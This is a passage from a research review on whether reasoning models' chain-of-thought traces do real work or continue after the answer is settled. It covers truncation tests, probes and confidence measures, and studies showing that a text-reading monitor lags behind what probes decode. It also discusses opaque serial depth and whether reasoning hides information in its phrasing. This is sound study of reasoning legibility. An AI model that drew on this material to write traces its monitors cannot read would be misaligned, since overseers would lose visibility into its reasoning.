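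Lorup avoided this problem by counting only tokens after the stable point, and still found more surplus. In Qwen3.5-9B, 54% of thinking tokens came after that point on a hard set of competition mathematics and advanced exam questions, and 64% on a broader set that included science, logic and code. Both shares are probably too low, because Lorup cut the traces at widely spaced points and so could detect a settled answer only some time after it had settled.

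Traces that ended in a wrong answer had nearly as much surplus reasoning as those that ended in a correct one. On the hard set, 59% of their tokens came after the stable point, compared with 65% for correct traces. Lorup describes the model as settling on an answer and then continuing to check it without changing it.

Very little of this is visible in the text. Lorup searched the traces for explicit statements such as "the answer is" and found the first one after which every such statement gave the final answer. Only 5% to 11% of tokens came after that point. A reader would therefore think the model was still working on the problem when, if forced to answer, it would already have given its final answer.

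Lorup also tested the surplus without relying on cut traces. He trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shortest correct traces among its own samples. On 8,983 problems, the resulting model, Concise-9B, wrote about two-thirds as many tokens as the original, with accuracy within one point. On the two sets with forced answers, the reasoning before the stable point shrank by 12% and the reasoning after it by 51%. In all, 86% of the reduction came from reasoning after the stable point, which counts as surplus under the truncation test.

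This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the trained model had to reach its answers by itself. But when Lorup let unfinished traces run on to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original model, 15 of them in competition mathematics. The training had evidently removed some reasoning that mattered on the longest problems.

### One sentence that settles the answer

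A surplus share gives the position of the stable point but not how the answer came to be stable. Scalena and colleagues looked at the model's confidence after each sentence, and argue that a single sentence usually does most of the work. They define confidence as the probability of the first token of the answer that the model would give if forced to. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, then the rise at that sentence is

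Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence after which confidence in the answer rises most. Suppose confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.12, 0.15, 0.85 and 0.90 after each of four sentences. The boundary is the third sentence, where confidence rises by 0.70. The text after the boundary has been called epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

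Every trace has a largest rise, including one whose confidence climbs in nearly equal steps, so the existence of a boundary shows nothing by itself. Two results suggest that the boundaries are real. The largest rise in gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces was, as already mentioned, typically 4.6 times the second largest. The confidence values themselves also fell into two groups. Scalena and colleagues rescaled each trace so that 0 was its confidence without reasoning and 1 its confidence after the full trace:

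rescaled confidence = (pᵢ − p₀) / (pₙ − p₀)

Most values were close to 0 or 1. If the model's confidence had grown gradually, many would have fallen in between.

The boundary's position depended strongly on the model. In gemma-4-26B-A4B it often came after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the benchmark, while in gpt-oss-20b it came after 43% to 68%. Averaged over models and benchmarks, it was closer to the middle of the trace than to the end. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the task, which conflicts with Liu and Wang's finding that harder benchmarks have later stable points.

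Some traces had real changes of answer before the boundary. Scalena and colleagues set a threshold halfway between a trace's confidence without reasoning and its confidence at the end. They counted a forced answer as an intermediate guess if it differed from the final answer and its confidence was above this threshold. Many of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces went straight from low confidence to the final answer, but a good proportion passed through one or more intermediate guesses first. These guesses had an average probability of 0.69, so the model was fairly confident in answers it later dropped.

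Traces with intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces without them. The guesses also tended to recur when the model attempted the same problem again. For pairs of traces, Scalena and colleagues divided the number of guesses the two shared by the number of different guesses across both, and the median was 0.71. A trace that guessed 12, 15 and 18 and another that guessed 12, 15 and 20 would score 2/4 = 0.5. A median of 0.71 is high, which suggests that the guesses come from the structure of the problem, perhaps from tempting partial results.

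After the boundary, nearly all the confident answers matched the final one. Words that suggest reconsideration, such as "wait" and "but", still opened sentences about as often as they had before the boundary. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after it, so a reader can't use these words to tell whether the answer is settled.

Probes could also detect the stages from the models' activations. Trained on MATH-500 traces, they classified each sentence as having no guess, an intermediate guess or the final answer. On held-out problems, a rule that waited for two "final answer" predictions in a row fired before the boundary in only 6% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 2% of Qwen3-14B's. The activations therefore carry information about whether the forced answer will last. This does not independently confirm that the model had settled, because the probes learned from labels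 that came from forced answers.

### Corrupting the numbers on each side

If the text after the boundary has no effect, damaging it should not change the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b's traces for the 2025 AIME. They randomly picked a fixed share of the numbers in part of a trace and shifted each up or down by 1 to 5, then forced an answer and checked whether it matched the original.

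| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives, numbers altered up to the boundary | Answer survives, numbers altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large and in the direction the view predicts, but the two conditions differ in more than the position of the damage. When the researchers altered numbers after the boundary, they left the rest of the trace in place, so the model could still read the intact text before it. When they altered numbers up to the boundary, they also removed all the later text, which might have corrected the errors or restated the answer.

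A fairer comparison would keep the later text in both conditions, but the model could then copy its answer from that text. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that a model given a finished chain of reasoning tends to read off the stated answer instead of following the steps again. With the ending intact, the model would probably give the same answer however badly the earlier text was damaged, so an unchanged answer would not show that the earlier text is unimportant.

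Copying may also explain part of the result. The sentence at the boundary often completes the decisive calculation, so altering numbers up to that point sometimes changes the answer where it first appears. The experiment cannot separate the effect of changing that answer from the effect of damaging the reasoning that led to it.

When half the numbers after the boundary were altered, 72% of the answers stayed the same and the rest changed, even though the text up to the boundary was intact and was enough to produce the original answer on its own. So the later text can affect the model's answer. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the later text, as the model originally wrote it, agreed with an answer that the earlier text already produced.

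### What the filter removes

Scalena and colleagues first removed traces where the model was already correct without reasoning or gained little confidence in the correct answer. The remaining traces began with a wrong answer and ended with a right one, which changes what conclusions the results can support.

Dropping these traces weakens the evidence for the view in one respect, because they include those in which the model had the right answer from the start and kept it, where all the reasoning would count as surplus. An average over all traces would therefore probably show the answer settling earlier than the boundaries in this study.

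In other respects the filter favors the view that later reasoning is surplus. It removes traces that ended on a wrong answer, including any in which the model reached the right answer and then abandoned it, as in the Nala trace. Late text makes the answer worse in those traces, so excluding them makes it less impressive to find that the text after the boundary is harmless and inactive.

The filter also rules out precommitment, since in every remaining trace the answer after reasoning differs from the answer before it. Scalena and colleagues' result therefore concerns cases where reasoning turns a wrong answer into a right one. In these cases, the change tends to happen at one identifiable sentence, and the model often writes much more afterward. They acknowledge that the later text might still adjust the model's confidence or help with follow-up questions, and that the words they used to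 force an answer may push the model to commit when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

### Forecasts made before any reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests precommitment directly. The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Eternis had trained to predict world events. Each prompt contained a question, such as where a court hearing would take place, and usually several news articles. They forced an immediate answer by inserting an empty thinking block, and compared that answer with the one the model gave most often after reasoning freely. They ran each version ten times per question.

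The immediate answer matched the usual reasoned answer on 67% of the questions in the main test set, and on 64% and 56% in two sets built from Al Jazeera's news coverage. The questions were open-ended, so chance agreement cannot explain much of this. The model's stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main set. Reasoning raised accuracy on that set by 1.9 points.

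Reasoning need not have caused every mismatch in the remaining third of questions, because reasoned answers to the same question also vary. Sarfati and colleagues measured this variation in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Even at the lowest sampling temperature they tried, where output is least random, only 66% of the model's reasoned answers matched its most common answer to the question, and the share fell steadily as the temperature rose. The comparison and the model are different, but the result suggests that 67% is a high rate for this kind of task.

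If the reasoned answer differed from the immediate one on a third of the questions but accuracy rose by only about two points, either most of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, or corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning made the right answer the most probable in 4% of cases and left the same wrong answer most probable in 72%.

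Reasoning raised the probability of the model's top answer on about two-thirds of the questions. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this to mean that reasoning sharpens a choice the model has mostly already made.

They also removed news articles from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt one at a time and compared the resulting traces. In 460 cases, removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two ordinary runs. This supports the view without relying on truncation, since something not reflected in the trace changed the forecast.

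However, we would expect this view to hold up well on forecasting. The 8-billion-parameter model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles in the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and on about 26% to 33% when they did not. Much of its success comes from finding an answer already in the prompt, and longer reasoning cannot supply a missing news report. Competition problems contain all the information needed to solve them, but the model still has to work out the answer. Datta and colleagues, like Liu and Wang, found the latest stable points on such problems.

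## The case that the trace does the work when the problem needs it

Answers settled earliest on tasks where the model could recall or look up what it needed, and latest in competition mathematics. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, a model often has its answer to an easy question from the start and the trace adds little, while its answer to a harder question develops as it writes.

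### Three ways to read the coming answer

They tested two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, on two multiple-choice benchmarks with four options per question. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, provided 5,280 usable questions, most of which test recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 science questions, which more often require several steps of reasoning. At successive points in each trace, the researchers tried three methods of predicting the model's final answer.

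One was the forced early answer, which they read from the probabilities of the four option letters.

The researchers also trained probes to predict R1's final MMLU answer from its activations. A simple probe that saw only one token's activations matched the final answer 32% of the time, little better than guessing. They therefore used a probe that learns which tokens in the partial trace matter most and pools their activations. Averaged over all positions in the trace, it matched the final answer 88% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random labels scored 28%, so the probe was probably not solving the questions by itself.

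In the last method, a second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, read only the text of the partial trace and named the answer the reasoning seemed to be heading for. This monitor had instructions not to solve the question, to treat a neutral run through the options as no evidence, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the forced answer or the probe reveals the model's final answer well before the monitor can identify it. At that point the model could already give its final answer, but a reader of the trace could not yet tell what it was. In a summary of the paper, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers say they aren't accusing models of deception. Reinforcement learning rewards traces that lead to correct answers, so a trace only has to be useful to the model that writes it. The monitor was also instructed to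 give no answer rather than guess early, which must account for some of its delay.

On MMLU, the forced answers and the probe often matched the final answer from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started much lower and rose at similar rates. The paper describes these GPQA starting points as around chance, which seems slightly too low for R1. At the start of the trace, the forced answer and the probe were both wrong on about 40% of questions, so at least one was right on about 60%. With two independent random guesses, at least one would be right on 44%.

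### The performativity rate

To put a number on this, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the curves rise. They smoothed each curve with a quadratic fit, took its slope in every 5% of the trace, and averaged the differences:

performativity rate = average of |slope of the forced-answer curve − slope of the monitor curve|

They calculated a second version of the rate with the probe in place of the forced answer. Suppose forced answers match the final answer 80% of the time at the start of the trace and 100% at the end, while the monitor's matches rise from 20% to 100%. The average slopes are 0.2 and 0.8 per full length of trace, so the rate is 0.6, which is also the gap between the two curves at the start. The rate always equals the starting gap when the monitor's curve is steeper throughout and the curves meet at the end.

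| Model and benchmark | Forced answer against monitor | Probe against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

R1 fits the argument almost perfectly. Its forced-answer rate is fifty times higher on MMLU than on GPQA, and the probe gives nearly the same result. gpt-oss-120b fits less well, because its rate on MMLU is less than twice its rate on GPQA. By this measure, much of its reasoning on hard science questions was performative too.

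I would be wary of that last inference, though not because of the model.

The formula takes an absolute value, so it doesn't show which curve rose faster. For most of the trace on GPQA, the most common outcome for gpt-oss-120b was that the forced answer and the probe both missed. Part of the 0.185 may therefore come from the monitor improving faster than the forced answers, which is the opposite of a trace concealing an answer the model can already give. gpt-oss-120b's traces also have fewer steps than R1's, which makes its curves noisier.

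Another weakness of the rate is that it measures only changes in the gap. If forced answers rose from 60% to 90% while the monitor rose from 30% to 60%, the rate would be zero, even though forced answers stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout. R1's GPQA result avoids this problem because its curves started close together.

### The same questions on smaller models

MMLU and GPQA differ in subject matter as well as difficulty, and models may have memorised more of MMLU's answers. Boppana and colleagues therefore also compared R1 with four smaller models distilled from it, all on the same MMLU questions.

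On average over the trace, the best probe matched the final answer 55% of the time for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion, 73% for 32 billion and 88% for R1. For R1, the match rate rose quickly to a high plateau. For the 7- to 32-billion models, it stayed flat and then rose late. For the smallest model, it started near chance and climbed sharply only in the second half. The smallest model apparently needed most of its trace to answer a question that R1 could answer at once.

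This fits the 2023 finding that reasoning changes fewer of a larger model's answers, but the evidence for a smooth trend with size is weak. The models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters had largely similar curves. The largest jump in size, from 32 to 671 billion parameters, also comes with a change in training, because R1 learned through reinforcement learning and the smaller models learned by imitation. Many of the probes for the 14-billion-parameter model failed completely, possibly because the probes' training was unstable.

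In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the trace than in the first, while probes showed no such drop. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may depend too heavily on whatever calculation the model is in the middle of.

### A recalled term and a line of Python

Difficulty also varies within a benchmark, as two of R1's MMLU traces show. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The trace still opened with a remark about needing to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, but the probability the probe gave B did not change.

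The other question was what `print tuple[0]` would output in Python 3. In Python 2 this line prints the first item of a list-like object, but in Python 3 it is an error because `print` needs parentheses. The probe's prediction initially leaned towards option B, which follows the Python 2 rule, and its confidence in B reached 90% after the trace had covered each option. At step 38 the trace reached the difference between the two versions, and the prediction shifted sharply to option C. An experimenter who stopped this trace at the first confident answer would have recorded the wrong one.

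Boppana and colleagues then checked whether visible changes of course are usually as meaningful as this one. They used a language model to label steps in which the trace backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realisation, and compared the other traces with those in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

| Model on MMLU-Redux | Steadily confident traces | Changes of course per 100 steps, steadily confident | Changes of course per 100 steps, all others |
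|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

In both models, changes of course were about twice as frequent when the model was not steadily confident, which is decent evidence that they reflect real uncertainty to some degree. The paper's abstract overstates this by saying that they occur almost exclusively in traces with large shifts in confidence. gpt-oss-120b changed course more often in its steadily confident traces than R1 did in its uncertain ones, so raw frequency isn't a sound basis for comparing models.

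Boppana and colleagues found no consistent local pattern linking individual reconsiderations to shifts in confidence. They looked for jumps of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the probe's favoured answer, then searched the next ten steps for reconsiderations. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after a jump as in windows without one on MMLU, but there was no such link on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures on MMLU were 59% after a jump and 35% otherwise, while on GPQA reconsiderations were less common after a jump. Changing the window length or the threshold changed the results substantially.

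An experiment that changes confidence directly gives a clearer result. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. Wherever a trace proposed an answer, they prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations at low ratings from those at high ratings to get a direction that corresponds to confidence.

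Adding this direction just after a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be a word like "wait" or "but" by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. Changes in internal confidence can therefore cause or prevent backtracking. But in ordinary traces, the rank correlation between the confidence rating and whether the model stopped there was only 0.15, so other influences evidently matter too. This may be why Boppana and colleagues found no reliable timing.

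Backtracking can reflect real uncertainty and still leave the answer unchanged. Cheng and colleagues found that 84% to 89% of traces proposed only one distinct answer, and did so about five to nine times on average. Most of that rechecking confirmed the answer the model already had, as we would expect if the surplus view were correct.

### What fits into a forward pass

The way these models compute plausibly explains the difficulty pattern. A model produces each token with a forward pass, which is one run through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can build on the results of earlier layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of dependent steps. Writing down intermediate results gets around this limit. Once "17 times 20 is 340" is in the trace, the next pass can start from 340 instead of calculating it.

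Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes how to measure this limit, based on an idea from Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation in a model that does not pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. If the steps a question needs fit within that depth, the model can answer correctly without written reasoning, and the truncation curve can start high. If they don't fit, the model must write down intermediate results, and the curve starts low and rises as those results appear.

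Even one extra step can be too much for a small model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test that gives the birth years of three people, then says which of them shares a birth year with each of three new people. To give the birth year of one of the new people, the model must identify the matching person from the first group and look up that person's year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, got about 50%, compared with 33% for picking one of the three years at random. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

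Stronger models can do more without writing any reasoning. In December 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the math problems that take a person 3.5 minutes this way. That time had been doubling every nine months, and at that rate it would reach almost nine minutes by December 2026. The human times behind the estimate were the model's own estimates.

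In a 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the model's time horizon for mathematics is much longer with written reasoning than without, but withholds the figures. The model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so the benefit seems to come from the ordinary meaning of the words and not from information hidden in the phrasing.

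A rising curve could partly reflect extra computation rather than the content of the trace, because each additional token gives the model another forward pass. Anthropic believes that its recent models gain a little from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning. But filler cannot carry an intermediate result to the next step, so the extra computation has to run almost entirely in parallel, which Anthropic considers much weaker than written reasoning.

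The explanation also means that a curve's starting height depends on the model as much as on the question. A later model may solve without a trace a problem that today's models need a long trace to solve, and its curve for that problem will then start high. A high start shows that the model could answer without the trace, but not that it did so, since it may have worked the answer out again in writing.

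A curve may be flat because the question was easy or because it was too hard for reasoning to help. The second explanation is presumably why many of the Humanity's Last Exam traces that Datta and colleagues collected kept one wrong answer throughout. The trace seems to matter most for problems that the model cannot solve immediately but can solve with written steps.

### Difficulty or model family

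Scalena and colleagues dispute the emphasis on difficulty, because where the commitment boundary fell in their traces depended more on the model family than on the benchmark.

Scalena and colleagues' filter explains much of the disagreement, because it removed traces for questions the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and such traces produce high, flat curves on MMLU. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions on an easy benchmark without reasoning, and 30 of 100 on a hard one. The filter leaves at most 10 questions from the first and 70 from the second, all of which the model cannot answer without reasoning. The two remaining sets are much closer in difficulty than the benchmarks' reputations suggest. The study also included no benchmark that relied mainly on recall.

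Their measure depends on how much a model writes after it settles on an answer. If two models both need 500 tokens to reach an answer, but one stops at 1,000 tokens and the other at 2,500, their boundaries fall at 50% and 20% of the trace. This would look like a large difference between model families in how early they reach an answer, although the models differ only in how long they keep checking it.

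Some of Scalena and colleagues' own results fit the difficulty view. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b's traces had a median length of 1,573 tokens when they contained one or two intermediate guesses and 5,910 when they contained more than three. Scalena and colleagues accept that more complex tasks may lead to less performative reasoning, because models spend more of the trace choosing between candidate answers.

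The rates from Boppana and colleagues also differ substantially between models. Moving from MMLU to GPQA lowers the forced-answer rate by 0.495 for R1 but by only 0.149 for gpt-oss-120b. Switching from R1 to gpt-oss-120b lowers the rate by about 0.17 on MMLU and raises it by about the same amount on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, the benchmark therefore mattered slightly less than the choice of model.

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run several model families on the same questions and keep every trace, including those that were correct from the start. They would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the tested models, such as how often people solve each question. If "easy" just meant that the model could answer without reasoning, the claim that easy questions have high starting points would be true by definition. Researchers should also compare families on the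 questions that every model fails without reasoning and solves with it, and separately count the tokens before and after the stable point.

The closest existing data come from Datta and colleagues, who ran two model families on the same four tasks and kept the easy questions. In every model setting, the share of traces whose answer never changed was at least 62 points higher for tool selection than for numeric mathematics. The largest difference between models on any single task was 37 points. These results favour difficulty as the main influence on whether a curve starts high, though the tasks also differed in answer format. The data don't show whether family has more influence on how long a model keeps writing after its answer settles.

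## The case that a forced answer measures the interruption

To force an answer, an experimenter stops the model partway through its reasoning and adds words the model did not write. A wrong answer may reflect this interruption more than how far the reasoning had got, but the comparisons so far treat forced answers as a fair measure of what the model had worked out by the cut. *The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) tested this by continuing from every cut in two ways, once with a forced answer and once by letting the model carry on.

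### Two readings of the same cut

Wang and Zhu tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking mode on and off, and gpt-oss-120b. The problems came from MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks that only the Qwen3 models attempted. They cut each trace at every tenth of its length, from 10% to 90%. At each cut, they forced an answer with the same cue and opened answer box as Scalena and colleagues, letting the model write up to 64 tokens greedily. They also sampled eight free continuations from the same cut and recorded how many ended correctly. Both measures count correct answers, so they give accuracy curves rather than agreement curves.

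The table gives the results after 10% of the trace.

| Model | MATH-500, continuation | MATH-500, forced | GPQA-Diamond, continuation | GPQA-Diamond, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 70% | 25% | 64% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

The gap was largest for gpt-oss-120b, which was also the most accurate model on MATH-500, with 96% on complete traces. Someone who saw only its forced answers would think it had barely started on most of these problems. The Qwen3 models had large gaps with thinking off as well.

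The gap narrows as the trace goes on. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, Wang and Zhu report a gap of 54 points at 10% of the trace, 44 at 20%, 29 at 30%, 9 at 50% and about 5 at 70%. (The first figure doesn't match the 41 points in the table above, also from their paper, and they don't explain the difference.) Nearly all of the early narrowing comes from improvement in the forced answers. In a finer test on 50 problems, forced accuracy rose from 32% after 2% of the trace to 91% at the midpoint, while the continuations stayed around 90%.

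The gap also appeared on HumanEval, but it is hard to interpret there because each answer is a whole function, and many functions don't fit in 64 tokens.

### A lost sign and an intermediate value

Two of Qwen3-32B's forced answers at the 10% cut show what can go wrong. All eight continuations from both cuts were correct.

One problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. Each pair of terms gives −1 and there are fifty pairs, so the sum is −50. The forced answer was 50 at the first cut and still 50 after 80% of the trace. An unfinished calculation could explain the missing minus sign at the first cut, but seems unlikely to explain it at 80%. The error may come from how the cue elicits the answer.

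The other problem defined f(x) as 2 to the power x and asked for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the square root of the last is 256. The forced answer was 4. Wang and Zhu describe this as f(1), the first step, but f(1) is 2, so the model had given the result of the second step. Dalton proposed this kind of error as an explanation for the dip in the addition curves.

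Wang and Zhu sorted 208 such failures by Qwen3-32B at the 10% cut. They attributed 59% to premature stopping, identified by an output of at most two characters, 30% to intermediate values, and 11% to near misses such as a wrong sign. These categories are looser than they look, since both of the answers above, 50 and 4, are short enough to count as premature stopping.

### How far the cue can shift the answers

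Wang and Zhu blame the gap on the added cue, which they say shifts the model away from the answers it would otherwise give. They measure the shift by total-variation distance. Take two probability distributions over the same possible answers, P and Q. For any set A of answers, compare the probability that P gives to the set with the probability that Q gives to it. The total-variation distance is the largest difference that any set produces:

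d(P, Q) = maximum over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Their bound states that the gap cannot exceed this distance:

P_free(correct answer) − P_forced(correct answer) ≤ d(P_free, P_forced)

The set containing only the correct answer is one of the sets in the comparison, and the gap is the difference for that set. The gap therefore cannot be larger than the largest difference across all the sets.

Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24 and has just written that 17 times 20 is 340. Its free continuations end on 408 in 80% of cases, on 398 in 15% and on 340 in 5%. Its forced answers are 340 in 70% of cases and 408 in 30%. The gap on the correct answer, 408, is 50 percentage points. But the probability that the answer is either 408 or 398 is 95% under free continuation and 30% under forcing, a difference of 65 points, and no other set of answers has a larger difference. The total variation distance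 is therefore 0.65, and the gap on the correct answer is only a lower bound on it.

By this reasoning, forcing shifted gpt-oss-120b's answers on MATH-500 by at least 0.70 on average at the 10% cut. The bound is correct, but it doesn't show that the cue caused the shift. The forced answer contains the cue, but it also lacks all the reasoning that the continuation goes on to write. The bound would hold in the same form if the cue did no harm and the model just needed more reasoning. Wang and Zhu count the narrowing of the gap along the trace as a successful prediction of their account, but a need for more reasoning would also make the gap narrow, because less work remains at later cuts.

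### A continuation can work the answer out again

The main objection to Wang and Zhu, whose paper is subtitled "Models Know the Answer Before They Can Say It", is that a free continuation is a fresh attempt at the rest of the problem. If it ends correctly, the model was able to get from the cut to the answer, but it may not have had the answer at the cut. Similarly, we can be nearly certain that a competent adult with pencil and paper will get 17 times 24 right, even before they have worked out a single digit.

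Their own controls mostly support the objection. A majority vote over eight attempts from scratch by Qwen3-32B was right on 87.6% of the solvable MATH-500 problems. Continuations from 10% of the trace were right 89.0% of the time, so the first tenth of the trace had added very little. The continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, about as long as the 2,163 tokens they replaced, and a model that already had its answer would hardly need that many. The success rate was already about 90% after 2% of the trace, or roughly 60 tokens, which is barely enough to restate a problem.

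In another control, Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens in the kept part of the trace with random ones. At the 10% cut, this lowered the success rate only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They conclude that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. It seems at least as likely that the model ignored the damaged text and solved the problem from the intact question.

If a model always solves a problem, its success rate is 100% before it writes anything, so the measure would also count the whole trace as text written after the answer was recoverable, even if no attempt could succeed without such a trace. Wang and Zhu's estimate that 52% to 88% of tokens come after that point is therefore poor evidence that those tokens are unnecessary. They also argue that the model must have encoded the answer by the time a continuation can recover it, but this doesn't follow if the continuation can calculate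 the answer.

GPQA-Diamond provides better evidence that the partial trace contributes something. On the solvable problems there, gpt-oss-120b's continuations beat its attempts from scratch by 3.4 points at the 10% cut and 8.8 points at the midpoint. Wang and Zhu also report larger advantages, of 20 to 37 points, for a stopping rule that votes among continuations, but the attempts from scratch in that comparison scored suspiciously low. A majority vote over eight full attempts by Qwen3-32B with thinking on scored 53.0%, although a single ordinary attempt scored 81%. Voting normally helps, so something else, perhaps a limit on length, probably lowered their scores.

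*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model may need a particular sentence to reach its answer, and may write that sentence late in nearly every attempt. Until the sentence appears, the model has not produced the answer and forced answers will be wrong, even though the earlier text had made the sentence almost inevitable and the answer therefore predictable.

The comparison between forced answers and free continuations used 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from ten hard mathematics problems. After each sentence, the researchers collected 100 forced answers and, separately, 100 free continuations. The forced answers shifted most at sentences where the model carried out a calculation, while the continuations shifted most where it chose a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Scalena and colleagues located their commitment boundary with forced answers, so a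 boundary that falls at a calculation may mark where the model obtained the number, after an earlier choice of method had already determined it.

### The wording of the cue

Wang and Zhu repeated the forced answers at the 10% cut with five different cues, using 100 MATH-500 problems.

| Reading at the 10% cut | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue with answer box | 35% | 27% | 26% |
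| More natural variant of it | 41% | 28% | 23% |
| Softer "answer is" wording | 35% | 29% | 18% |
| "Final answer:" | 17% | 16% | 11% |
| Request for a bare number | 5% | 22% | 0% |
| Free continuation | 80% | 78% | 94% |

Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the same partial traces ranged from 5% to 41% depending on the cue. That spread is as large as many of the differences between models that researchers have inferred from forced answers, so comparing curves from papers that used different cues is risky. But no cue came near the accuracy of the continuations, and better wording would probably not close the gap.

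Wang and Zhu ranked the cues by how unnatural each should seem to a model, and the ranking perfectly matched the order of the average gaps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because there were only five cues and Wang and Zhu ranked them by their own judgement. The 0% for gpt-oss-120b also seems to reflect the cue's failure to get any final answer more than what the model could answer.

Another detail may lower all of Wang and Zhu's forced scores. Their formula for the forced prompt has no marker to close the thinking block, whereas Datta and colleagues insert one before the cue. If Wang and Zhu's code also omits the marker, the cue appears in the middle of the reasoning of a model in thinking mode, where a boxed expression may not be the final answer.

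The text just before the cut can affect a forced answer as much as the cue does. At 90 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's forced answer was correct, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction that gave a wrong number as the new answer. Answers forced immediately afterward were correct 32.2% of the time and repeated the wrong number 64.4% of the time. When the model instead continued freely from the same text, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. Inserting an admission of a mistake with no number left 91.7% of forced answers correct, so the drop in accuracy came mainly from the wrong number.

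*The Last Word Often Wins* reports a similar effect for 60 chains of reasoning that had no concluding line. When the experimenters added a line stating a wrong answer, the model gave that answer in 61.7% of trials. A line stating the right answer raised accuracy from 16.7% to 56.7%.

Models often write down a number and reject it a sentence later. If the trace is cut between those two sentences, the forced answer may be a number the model would have rejected had it continued. Some of the brief reversals that Datta and colleagues counted, and then smoothed away, could have arisen this way.

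### Reasoning after the inserted marker

Everything so far would make forced answers look worse than they should. But forcing can also fail because the model doesn't stop reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues closed the thinking block at 160 cuts without adding an answer cue and let the model write up to 220 tokens. After 69% of the cuts, the model gave no boxed answer and tended to resume reasoning. The agreement they reported between forced and unforced answers therefore comes only from the other 49 cuts, where the model was probably already closest to answering.

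Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, 2025) compared closing the reasoning block alone with also imposing an answer format. They tested Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Magistral-Small on mathematics and programming. After early cuts on hard problems, answers were up to ten times as long as after a complete trace, because the models kept reasoning in them. Imposing the format tended to shorten the mathematics answers but also made them less accurate, so the extra text had evidently helped. The format made little difference in programming, because the models often moved their reasoning into code comments.

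Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that after an experimenter inserts the end-of-thinking marker, a model sometimes carries on reasoning and later writes a second marker of its own. They counted second markers in four models on five benchmarks, using two early-stopping methods to decide where to cut the reasoning. On average, fewer than 3% of answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-14B contained one. The rate was 16% or 28% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, depending on the stopping method, and 34% or 23% for QwQ-32B. No answer contained a second marker when the model had ended its thinking by itself.

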